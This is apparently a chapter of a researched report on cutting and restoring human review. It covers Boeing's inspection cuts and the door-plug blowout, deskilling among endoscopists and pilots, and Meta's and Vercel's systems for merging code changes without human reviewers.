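When a Boeing mechanic finishes a job, such as tightening a nut or connecting a wire, a quality inspector traditionally checks the work and signs off on it. Building an airplane takes tens of thousands of these jobs. Inspectors also look for debris before mechanics close up a section.

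The FAA provides a second layer of oversight by approving Boeing's quality manual and auditing its factories. Each finished plane also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA can issue the certificate itself or delegate the task to a group of Boeing employees who act on its behalf. When it delegates, Boeing employs both the inspectors and the people who make the final check.

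### The case for fewer inspections

In late 2018, Boeing told the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM), the union that represents its mechanics and inspectors, that it would eliminate thousands of inspections. Boeing had just over 3,000 inspectors in the Seattle area. *Boeing revamps quality control* (Gates, 2019) reported that the company planned to cut about 450 of their positions in 2019 and perhaps as many in 2020, and to move the inspectors to other work. The union says the removals began in 2017. *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024) cites the union's count that Boeing had cut the inspections on each 737 MAX from 14,300 to around 11,000 by 2019.

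Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, a vice president who had come from the car industry, led the plan. He argued that better tools and designs would help mechanics do each job right the first time. Engineers redesigned some connectors, for example, so that electricians could not join the wrong wires. On the 787, a mechanic used an electronic ribbon to measure the gaps at 120 bolts where the wing joins the body. The tool sent the measurements directly to the shop that makes pieces to fill the gaps. Inspectors checked this work on every plane until the data showed few defects, and then only periodically. In processes that Boeing considered stable, meaning they produced few defects, inspectors might check one part in 100 or one in 1,000. Mechanics would also spend less time waiting for an inspector.

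To support removing inspections, Boeing said that recorded defects per plane had fallen by 20 percent between 2017 and 2018, and that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at finding defects. The second figure is a poor argument for removing them. Inspectors who caught 87 out of 100 defects would miss 13. If mechanics made 20 percent fewer defects and nobody inspected their work, 80 would remain. Mechanics would have to make 87 percent fewer defects to match the old result without inspectors. They may have improved by more than average in the jobs Boeing selected. Gonzalez-Beltran thought they depended too much on a second person to find their mistakes, but the overall figures do not show whether he was right.

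The 20 percent fall was also open to doubt because it depended on inspectors recording the defects they found. Several told their union that managers pressed them to have defects fixed without recording them, and the union accused Boeing of then using the improved figures to justify fewer inspections. FAA investigators confirmed one complaint that employees had reworked faulty wiring without recording it, and noted a similar earlier case. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases. One inspector told Gates that many experienced mechanics had recently left and that he expected their replacements to cause more defects. If he was right, past results were a poor guide to future ones.

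### An audit that brought inspectors back

For some jobs, Boeing already had a rule for bringing inspections back, based on sample audits. Auditors from a separate department watched mechanics do a random selection of jobs, and Boeing could inspect less as long as enough of the jobs passed. Gates's *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* describes what happened when too few passed.

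In the last three months of 2018, auditors watched 1,200 of the 60,000 jobs that make electrical connections between parts of the 747, 767 and 777, so that lightning and static can leave the plane safely. Mechanics did 93 percent of the jobs they watched correctly, below the required 95 percent. Under Boeing's rules, inspectors had to go back to checking all these jobs until ten planes in a row met the standard.

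The sample was large enough that the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the same rate applied to all 60,000 jobs, mechanics did about 4,200 of them wrong. The true number may have been higher, since mechanics probably take more care when an auditor is watching. Boeing said that later checks would catch remaining problems before delivery.

As under the switching rules for factory deliveries, no one had to argue that inspection was worth its cost. But returning to sampling could take a long time. Boeing was building one 747 every 40 working days, so if it counted each model separately, ten planes would take 400 working days for the 747, compared with 60 for the 777.

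### How the union and the FAA reversed the plan

Boeing took much longer to bring back the inspections it had removed outright. In April 2019, the company agreed to let a union committee examine every change that eliminated inspections, and promised to restore any inspections whose removal the committee showed had hurt quality. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted inspections back. The union could also take its objections directly to the FAA. A month later, The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors* reported that the company was still going ahead with the job cuts.

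In the second half of 2020, committee members filed four complaints with the FAA describing ten cases in which Boeing had replaced in-person inspections with random sampling or a mechanic's own sign-off. In May 2021, the FAA found that Boeing had broken its rules in all ten. According to Tully, the agency objected that Boeing had given inspection authority to production workers who lacked the right training or certification.

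The FAA therefore did not base its decision on Boeing's defect rates. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that an FAA official later said the agency had not cared who did the inspections, but that the workers who took them over were less skilled than the previous inspectors. IAM wrote in 2021 that mechanics often did not know that Boeing had removed an inspection. Those mechanics may have kept relying on a second check that no longer existed.

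Inspections of thousands of precisely drilled rivet holes in the plane's skin were among the first to return, in the fall of 2020, according to the union. Boeing finished the corrections that the FAA required in 2023, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The company's quality department must now assess the risks and get a second approval before it hands an inspection to production workers. Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president of quality, said of the removals that "we have undone it", and that she did not think the company had properly examined all the risks.

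It is unclear whether every inspection came back. In January 2024, Boeing said it had reinstated every check removed under the plan (Gates, 2024, *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*), but the union was still asking for thousands of inspections the following month (Fortune, 2024). The FAA told the Senate subcommittee that it had found no evasion of the rules. But some Boeing employees who made parts and smaller assemblies were still inspecting their own work in 2024, and the FAA acknowledged that this looked like a conflict of interest.

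The subcommittee's staff wrote that Boeing eliminated 900 inspector positions in 2019 and 2020, but Boeing says it never reduced those positions. IAM reported in 2021 that the company was recalling many laid-off inspectors, so some did lose their jobs. The pandemic may have contributed to those layoffs.

### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving upward were missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

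The accident drew attention back to the inspections Boeing had removed, but the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) does not list those removals in its findings or its probable cause statement. Boeing still required an inspection after workers reopened a finished part of the plane, but that inspection depended on a document called a removal record, which nobody created.

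In September 2023, Boeing needed to open the plug so that a supplier's workers could replace five faulty rivets beside it. A removal record would have listed the steps for closing the plug and the inspections required. Someone opened the plug without a record on September 18, and someone closed it without the bolts the next day. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed it.

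On September 20, an inspector gave the final sign-off for the task that had turned up the rivet problem. She checked that others had signed for the rivet work but did not look at the plane, so her sign-off, much like the foreclosure affidavits, relied on other people's signatures. Boeing's review found that she should have repeated the inspections listed for the task. However, a quick look would probably not have revealed the missing bolts, because interior panels already covered the plug.

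Boeing's instructions for removal records ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing substantially revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023, but employees continued to remove parts without the right paperwork. Investigators found proper records of plug openings or removals on 28 planes since 2018. Records cannot show how many times workers opened a plug without recording it.

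Few employees knew how to open and close a door plug. Boeing usually gave the job to one member of its 24-person door team, who had about 25 years' experience, but he was on leave on the days this plug was opened and closed. The four other team members whom the NTSB interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. No one from the team was on duty when this one was closed.

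The executive in charge of the 737 program told the NTSB that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from about half to between 25 and 30 percent. Boeing had not assessed the risks of relying on less experienced workers. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's ineffective surveillance contributed.

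### The FAA takes over the final check, then gives it back

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Michigan Public reported that FAA inspectors would keep doing the final inspections on new 787s until the agency was satisfied on several points, including Boeing's quality control.

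The FAA was also worried about the Boeing engineers who approved aircraft systems on its behalf. Many lacked the necessary experience because older colleagues had retired early, according to AVweb's *FAA To Start Vetting, Monitoring Boeing Inspectors*. From January 2022, the agency planned to interview every candidate itself and assign each appointee an adviser.

Boeing delivered the plane with the missing bolts while the FAA was issuing all certificates for new MAX jets. The agency's final check missed the error, probably because the interior panels hid it. Making that check stricter does little to catch mistakes that later work covers up.

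This helps explain why the FAA might want its inspectors to do other work. From September 29, 2025, the agency let Boeing certify 737 MAX and 787 planes every other week, and certified them itself in the weeks between. The FAA (2025) said the change would let more of its inspectors observe critical stages of assembly. On July 20, 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing all certificates for both models. The FAA (2026) explained that, over eight months, findings about production quality had been comparable in its own weeks and Boeing's.

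Alternating weeks was a fairer test than comparing results before and after a handover, because FAA and Boeing staff examined planes from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing's staff presumably knew that the FAA would compare their findings with its own, and both groups could have missed the same defects even if their findings were similar. The FAA's announcement gives no figures for the defects found and does not specify a defect level at which the agency would take back the job of issuing certificates.

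### Inspectors, experience and time

By January 2024, Boeing had about 3,600 inspectors, 20 percent more than at its peak before the pandemic. The number of inspectors per plane had probably risen by more than that, because the company was building only 30 to 38 of its 737s a month before the accident, compared with 52 in 2018.

Experience was harder to replace. About 6,000 union members, almost a fifth of the total, left between 2019 and 2021, and Boeing hired 3,500 machinists in 2023 alone. A Boeing spokesperson told Tully that the loss of knowledge was "especially acute in quality compliance". In a six-week audit after the accident, the FAA recorded 23 cases of employees not following procedures or lacking proficiency.

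Boeing could add inspections quickly once it decided to. In 2024, it and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the 737's fuselages, took five weeks to set up a checkpoint where teams could examine seven fuselages at once, according to Rosenblatt in *Boeing expects more changes at supplier Spirit Aero as merger approaches*. After the failed audit of electrical connections, Boeing brought inspectors back within about a month of the period the audit covered. But it completed the FAA's corrections roughly five years after announcing the wider removals. About half of that time passed before the FAA ruled on the union's complaints.

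The effect of the restored inspections on output is hard to isolate, because the pandemic and the grounding of the MAX disrupted production far more. After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the limit had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026. The pressure to hurry continued after production slowed. In a May 2024 survey of about 2,100 manufacturing employees, only 47 percent agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

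Boeing now requires new members of the door team to watch each task on a set list, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. This should work well for routine jobs, but the Renton factory recorded door plug openings or removals on only six planes between the start of 2022 and September 2023. If opening a plug is on the list, a new employee who worked on every such plane would need almost three years to reach ten, unless Boeing provided a mock-up for practice.

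## Whether reviewers' skills survive disuse

Boeing's door team was short of skill mainly because experienced people had left or were away. People who stay in a job can also lose skill if software takes over the work that kept them in practice. If their organization later asks them to review that work, they may miss more errors than they used to. Some of the best evidence comes from doctors and airline pilots working with their software switched off.

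### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can mark possible growths on the video during the procedure.

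In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared detection rates at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced this software in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a randomized trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The main comparison covered only colonoscopies performed without the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

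In about the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In a similar period afterward, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. This drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

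The doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the hypothetical firm's reviewers declined by the same proportion, they would catch about 47 percent of errors instead of 60 percent. At a 2 percent error rate, restoring review would then return about $3.80 an item instead of $4.80, still well above its $2 cost.

### Why the cause is uncertain

The study had no comparison group of clinics that went without the software in the same months, so anything else that changed at the time could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with the software. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.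 The doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took.

The later patients may have had fewer adenomas than the earlier ones, judging by the results from days when the software was on. With its help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients, compared with 28.4 percent when they had worked unaided before, although this difference could be due to chance. Similar software had raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points in 20 earlier randomized trials, so doctors using it should have found more than before if adenomas were still as common.

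Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, based on the same figures, that trials may exaggerate the software's benefit because the doctors tested without it have already become worse through using it. On that reading, the Polish clinics gained nothing from the software even when it was on.

Luck may also explain part of the decline. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, as we would expect if their early rates were high partly by luck.

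The speed of the decline makes a loss of skill less likely. The doctors had decades of experience, and they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without the software. They may instead have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who rely on such tools become less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. Automation complacency would then be carrying over to days without the software, and doctors might recover from it faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

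In the same journal's letters section, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that it is reasonable for doctors to practice a task less when a tool does it reliably, and to turn their attention to other parts of the job. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommended measuring performance with and without AI separately. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for more rigorous trials.

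### Doctors who stopped using the software

In a longer Norwegian trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between 2021 and 2025 (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

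The table compares the two studies. The Polish figures count patients with at least one adenoma of any size, and the Norwegian figures count patients with at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) 5 millimeters or larger.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
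| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from a 24 percent decrease to a 12 percent increase. A decline as large as Poland's, where the odds fell by about 31 percent, is therefore unlikely among these doctors, but the trial could have missed a smaller one.

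The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once the software is gone. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 colonoscopies each in the final phase, so a brief dip at the start could be missed in the overall rate.

The results might also differ because the experienced Norwegian doctors paid the software little attention and so did not come to depend on it, which would explain why they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps under 5 millimeters, so it might not have detected the same problem if the Polish doctors missed mainly small growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas suggests.

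The evidence for the less experienced group is weaker. These doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single Japanese center also found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies done without the software. The research team included developers of the software. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who already detected many adenomas improved even when working unaided. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate without the software as with it, and suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. That would be a problem with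 using the software rather than a lasting loss of skill.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, said in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that more studies were needed to confirm deskilling and that nobody had an established solution to it.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots have left more of their work to automation than these doctors did, and for longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in planes with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and guides it along a programmed route.

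The pilots first flew with and without the autopilot and the flight director, a display of the control movements needed to stay on the route. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying without either, but only two still practiced it even occasionally. They still flew reasonably well without these aids. On arrival at the airport, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48 occasions. On autopilot, they missed the speed by that much on 4 of 48 occasions, a difference that could be due to chance.

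The pilots had more trouble when the researchers asked them to navigate by radio beacon instead of the flight management computer, which none of them still practiced. Fifteen of the 16 remembered how to tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, but many then lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

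The last test most resembled review. The researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings and made some instruments give false readings. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not follow up. Five pilots did not compare a faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. A reviewer could fail in the same way, by sensing that a result is odd but approving it without checking it against anything else.

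Pilots who sometimes practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures. Attention predicted performance better than practice did. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

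Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots preserve their thinking skills by following closely what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but pilots who concentrate less may perform worse regardless of how automation has affected their skills. Nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost.

In an earlier experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. US rules reflect a similar distinction. A pilot may fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but may fly by instruments only if the break was no longer than six months.

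Rules based on time away from flying would not have caught the problems seen in the simulator. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but the automation had done much of the navigation. An organization that counts the cases a reviewer signs could miss similar problems, because signing cases that software has already decided may give the reviewer little practice in deciding them.

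### How fast unused skills fade

Researchers who pool many experiments on forgetting usually report the loss as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of −0.38 means the average person after a break does worse than about 65 percent of people did just after training.

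That is the average loss in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results from 35 papers. The loss was −0.08 for breaks of less than a day. For longer breaks it ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, but it did not grow steadily with time. An older analysis of 189 results found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of −1.4 after more than a year of disuse. After a loss that large, the average person would do worse than about 92 percent of people just after training. Physical skills held up better than mental ones, as they did among the pilots.

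Both sets of figures show that the loss can be large, but they differ on how it depends on time. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which covered short breaks from practice. It gathered 1,344 results from 457 reports, but only for skills that involve physical movement, so it is a better guide for pilots and surgeons than for people who review documents.

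These analyses cover people who stopped using a skill altogether. An experienced reviewer who still handles some cases unaided will probably lose less skill. People also usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, because they retain some of it even when they can no longer perform well. Someone who was once a good reviewer may therefore need only brief practice to become one again.

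### Out of practice, gone, or never trained

When an organization restores review, some of its experts may be out of practice, others may have left, and newcomers may never have learned the work because software already handled it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT company that had both out-of-practice experts and newcomers who had never learned the work. The company did accounting for other businesses. For more than a decade, it had used specialized software to calculate the declining value of its clients' equipment and other fixed assets, and to prepare the tax reports. In 2015, it switched to a general accounting system that left much of this work to its accountants.

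One accountant had done the calculations by hand before the specialized software arrived, but had forgotten much of what she knew. A second had never done them by hand. Both had trusted the old software and rarely used its explanations. They could not tell the company which functions the new system would need, because they did not know everything the old one did. One necessary adjustment was left out as a "luxury feature", and the accountants took about a year to notice that no one was making it.

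This was a case of organizational forgetting, the loss of know-how by an organization as a whole. The accountants had not left, but neither they nor the people choosing the new system knew all the steps the work required. The company might have avoided the error by keeping a written description of what the old software did.

The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, taking courses and working backward from the old software's reports, which they could still open. They wrote manuals for themselves and future colleagues. For the hardest cases, the company paid the old software's supplier for advice. The researchers did not measure how long the recovery took, or whether the accountant who had once known the work recovered faster than the one who had not.

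*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same case, warns that workers and managers may both fail to notice skills fading. Asking reviewers whether they feel ready is therefore a poor test. Planting errors for them to catch would be a better one, especially if the organization varied the errors so that reviewers could not just learn a few familiar ones.

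The colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced doctors can regain lost skill much faster than new doctors can be trained. If the experienced Norwegian doctors lost any skill, they regained it soon enough that their average over the final phase was close to normal. Pedersen and colleagues cite research finding that a trainee needs 325 colonoscopies to reach adequate detection in male patients and 539 in female patients. At ten colonoscopies a week, reaching the higher number would take at least a year.

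When an expert leaves, the time needed to restore the skill depends on whether the organization can get that person back. Boeing recalled many of its laid-off inspectors, who probably needed less training than new recruits. An organization that waits until its former experts have retired or found other work has to train newcomers, and it may have no one left to teach them. Rare work also takes longer to learn. Trainees on Boeing's door team could wait years to practice a job that their factory seldom did.

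Newcomers can fail to learn even when they are doing the work. Lenharo describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is a large part of a code reviewer's job. The experiment covered a single task, so it does not show whether the gap would persist over months of work.

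The less experienced Norwegian doctors had a better result. The software helped them find more polyps, and when they stopped using it, they did not clearly keep this gain but were no worse than before they started. But each of them had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the trial provides little evidence about people who use such software from their first day. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who learn a task with AI agents may never acquire the knowledge they need to intervene, as Bainbridge feared about the second generation of plant operators.

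The accountants and engineers were mostly producing work rather than reviewing it, and reviewing takes somewhat different skills. Knowing how to do a task helps in checking it. The Finnish company's accounting manager disliked losing the software, but thought that doing the calculations by hand had made staff better at spotting figures that did not make sense. The pilots, however, often failed to check a faulty instrument even though they could still fly the plane by hand. People who are good at a job may therefore need separate practice in finding faults, including unfamiliar ones.

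## Choosing which code changes need no human reviewer

The engineers in Anthropic's experiment used an AI assistant for one small task. At large software companies, AI agents now write code faster than engineers can read it, and some companies no longer require a person to read all of it. Meta and the web-hosting company Vercel use software to pick out changes unlikely to do harm, and send the rest to human reviewers. One team at StrongDM, which makes security software, forbids human review of code.

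### What code review is for

An engineer who wants to change a shared codebase submits a pull request, which shows the lines she would add or remove. A colleague reads it, sometimes asks for corrections, and approves it before the change merges. Automated tests also run on the change. Meta usually releases new code in stages, so engineers can withdraw it if something breaks.

In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) list several purposes of review besides finding bugs. Programmers take more care when they know a colleague will read their code. Reviewers suggest better designs and make code easier to read. They also learn about parts of the codebase they did not write, and teams use review to keep their work consistent with each other's.

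Engineers become familiar with the codebase by reading each other's changes, and they would need that familiarity if they had to take over review again. Software can look for bugs and unclear code, but it can't replace this way of learning. Adams and colleagues consider the loss acceptable so far because the changes they automate differ from those people usually review. They mention an analysis that supports this but do not show its results, and they warn that the tradeoff may change as automation spreads.

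### More code than engineers can read

The number of changes per developer per month at Meta rose by 51 percent over one year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the increase. Changes submitted by people also roughly doubled in size. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer was producing about three times as much code for others to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

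Other companies have had similar growth. Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company re-examined its quality controls, including its tests and its ability to undo changes.

*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives internal Meta figures that Reuters obtained. Changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220 percent in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by only 36 percent. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40 percent, and the time employees spent fixing them rose by 70 percent. If the figures cover the same systems, incidents per change fell by more than half even though total incidents rose. A low incident rate per change can therefore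 be misleading when the number of changes is growing this fast.

### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, where "diff" is Meta's word for a pull request), first sorts changes by author. Employees write some of them. Others come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places. Some codemods follow fixed rules, while others use AI, so their edits can vary. A third source is RACER, an AI agent that follows stored instructions called runbooks to do routine jobs such as removing unused code.

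RADAR next checks whether the change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, and code that already needs additional reviews. An employee submitting a change must work in engineering or data science, or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and must belong to a team with an on-call rotation for responding when its code fails. RADAR also rejects employees' changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain kinds of file.

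Each RACER runbook must qualify separately. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents and had few of its changes reverted or rejected by engineers. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues do not specify. Each runbook has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. It also blocks those with words such as "test" in their names, so that an agent cannot alter the company's tests unsupervised.

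A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Meta sets its limits as percentiles, so P5 admits only the 5 percent of changes with the lowest estimated risk, and P50 admits the lower-risk half. The table shows the usual limits, which each organization within Meta can change.

| Source of the change | Risk limit | AI review of each change | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
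| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No | People approve the program once |
| AI codemod or ordinary RACER runbook | P20 | Yes | None if it passes |
| RACER runbook with a strong safety record | P50 | Yes | None if it passes |
| Employee | P5 | Yes | After landing, or none if it meets stricter criteria |

Next, a language model reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Formatting, comments and the removal of unused code count as safe. Apparent bugs, security weaknesses and large structural changes count as risks. The model can approve a change only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. For automated changes, one group at Meta relies on this step and effectively skips the risk score.

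Automated checks must also pass. Adams and colleagues say little about these checks except that test results must be in an allowed state. Changes from automated sources then land after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. An employee whose change passes can land it at once and have a colleague review it later. RADAR waives the later review if the change also meets stricter criteria, which the paper does not specify. The employee can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

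### Returning changes to human reviewers

The 60-day rule resembles the switching rules for factory deliveries, applied to each runbook separately. After a single incident, a runbook's changes go back to human reviewers, whatever the benefits of automation. Meta can also pause automation for any use that causes incidents. The daily cap limits the damage in the meantime, but a trusted runbook that developed a fault could still land 2,000 bad changes in a day if nobody noticed during the delay.

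Once a runbook qualifies to skip human review, fewer people look at its changes and can reject them. Rejections therefore become a less informative part of its record, which comes to depend mainly on reverts and incidents. Auditing a sample of the changes would fill this gap, but Adams and colleagues do not describe such an audit.

Another weakness of percentile limits is that they can loosen as code quality falls, whereas a factory's AQL is a fixed standard. If Meta keeps recalculating the ranking from recent changes, the safest half will still qualify under P50 however risky the code has become overall.

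At its peak, RADAR examined about 25,000 changes a day. If it approved 60 percent of them, switching it off completely would send about 15,000 changes a day back to engineers. If each took ten minutes to read, that would add 2,500 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than 300 people full time at a company that was already behind on reviews. Meta could reduce the load by stopping the agents that generate routine changes, much as a factory must hold back its product under ASTM's rules until inspectors are ready.

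### Why the comparison flatters RADAR

RADAR had examined 535,290 code changes and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it examined had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

Both ratios compare changes that Meta selected for their low risk with all the rest, so RADAR would have looked good even if its review had contributed nothing. Suppose that, when people review everything, low-risk changes cause 1 incident per 100,000 changes and other changes cause 100. If ending human review of the low-risk changes doubled their rate to 2, it would still be one-fiftieth of the rate for the others.

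The risk model could produce much of the difference by itself. Adams and colleagues give an example of its intended performance in which it flags 10 percent of changes, including 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, before anyone reviewed either group. RADAR's other filters remove still more of the risky changes.

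The rates also include about 204,000 changes that RADAR examined but did not land. Human reviewers handled some of these, and any that their authors abandoned could not cause an incident, so the rates do not directly measure how unreviewed code performed. At the peak pace, RADAR would examine 535,000 changes in about three weeks, so much of the record may be too recent to include faults that take months to appear.

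A footnote may provide better evidence. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although the footnote's wording is ambiguous. That judgment at least addresses whether human review would have prevented the incidents, but the paper does not give the number of incidents or describe how the experts reached their view. Meta could get a firmer answer by randomly sending some eligible changes to human reviewers, as the Swedish trial did with mammograms.

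The evidence on the threshold is weaker still. Meta relaxed the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so changes from the second-safest quarter could qualify too. Afterward, RADAR approved 60.31 percent of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues do not report the earlier share, so the size of the effect is unknown. They conclude that safety did not suffer, but their revert and incident rates cover all 535,000 changes, so a rise among the newly admitted ones could be hidden.

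RADAR seems to save time. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35 percent lower for changes handled by RADAR than for changes reviewed by people. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100 percent. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330 percent longer.

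A serious failure at Meta let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to replace the owner's email address, according to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*. In Daring Fireball's *Why Is Meta Destroying Its Engineering Organization?* (2026), engineers blame code that AI had both written and reviewed. It is unclear whether RADAR approved that code.

### Vercel's reviews without comments

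Vercel's largest codebase contains its public website, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Engineers submit more than 400 pull requests to it each week, and until recently each one needed a person's approval. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the company changed that rule. Pull requests had been waiting an average of 29 hours. Reviewers had approved 52 percent of them without comment, and 18 percent in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that mandatory review "was already theater".

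The figures do not establish that, because a reviewer who reads a correct change may have nothing to add, and five minutes is long enough to check a new button color. After Vercel made review optional for low-risk changes, engineers still reviewed 43 percent of them, and 70 percent of those reviews also had no comments. These reviews were voluntary, so engineers presumably found some of them useful, perhaps for learning about each other's work.

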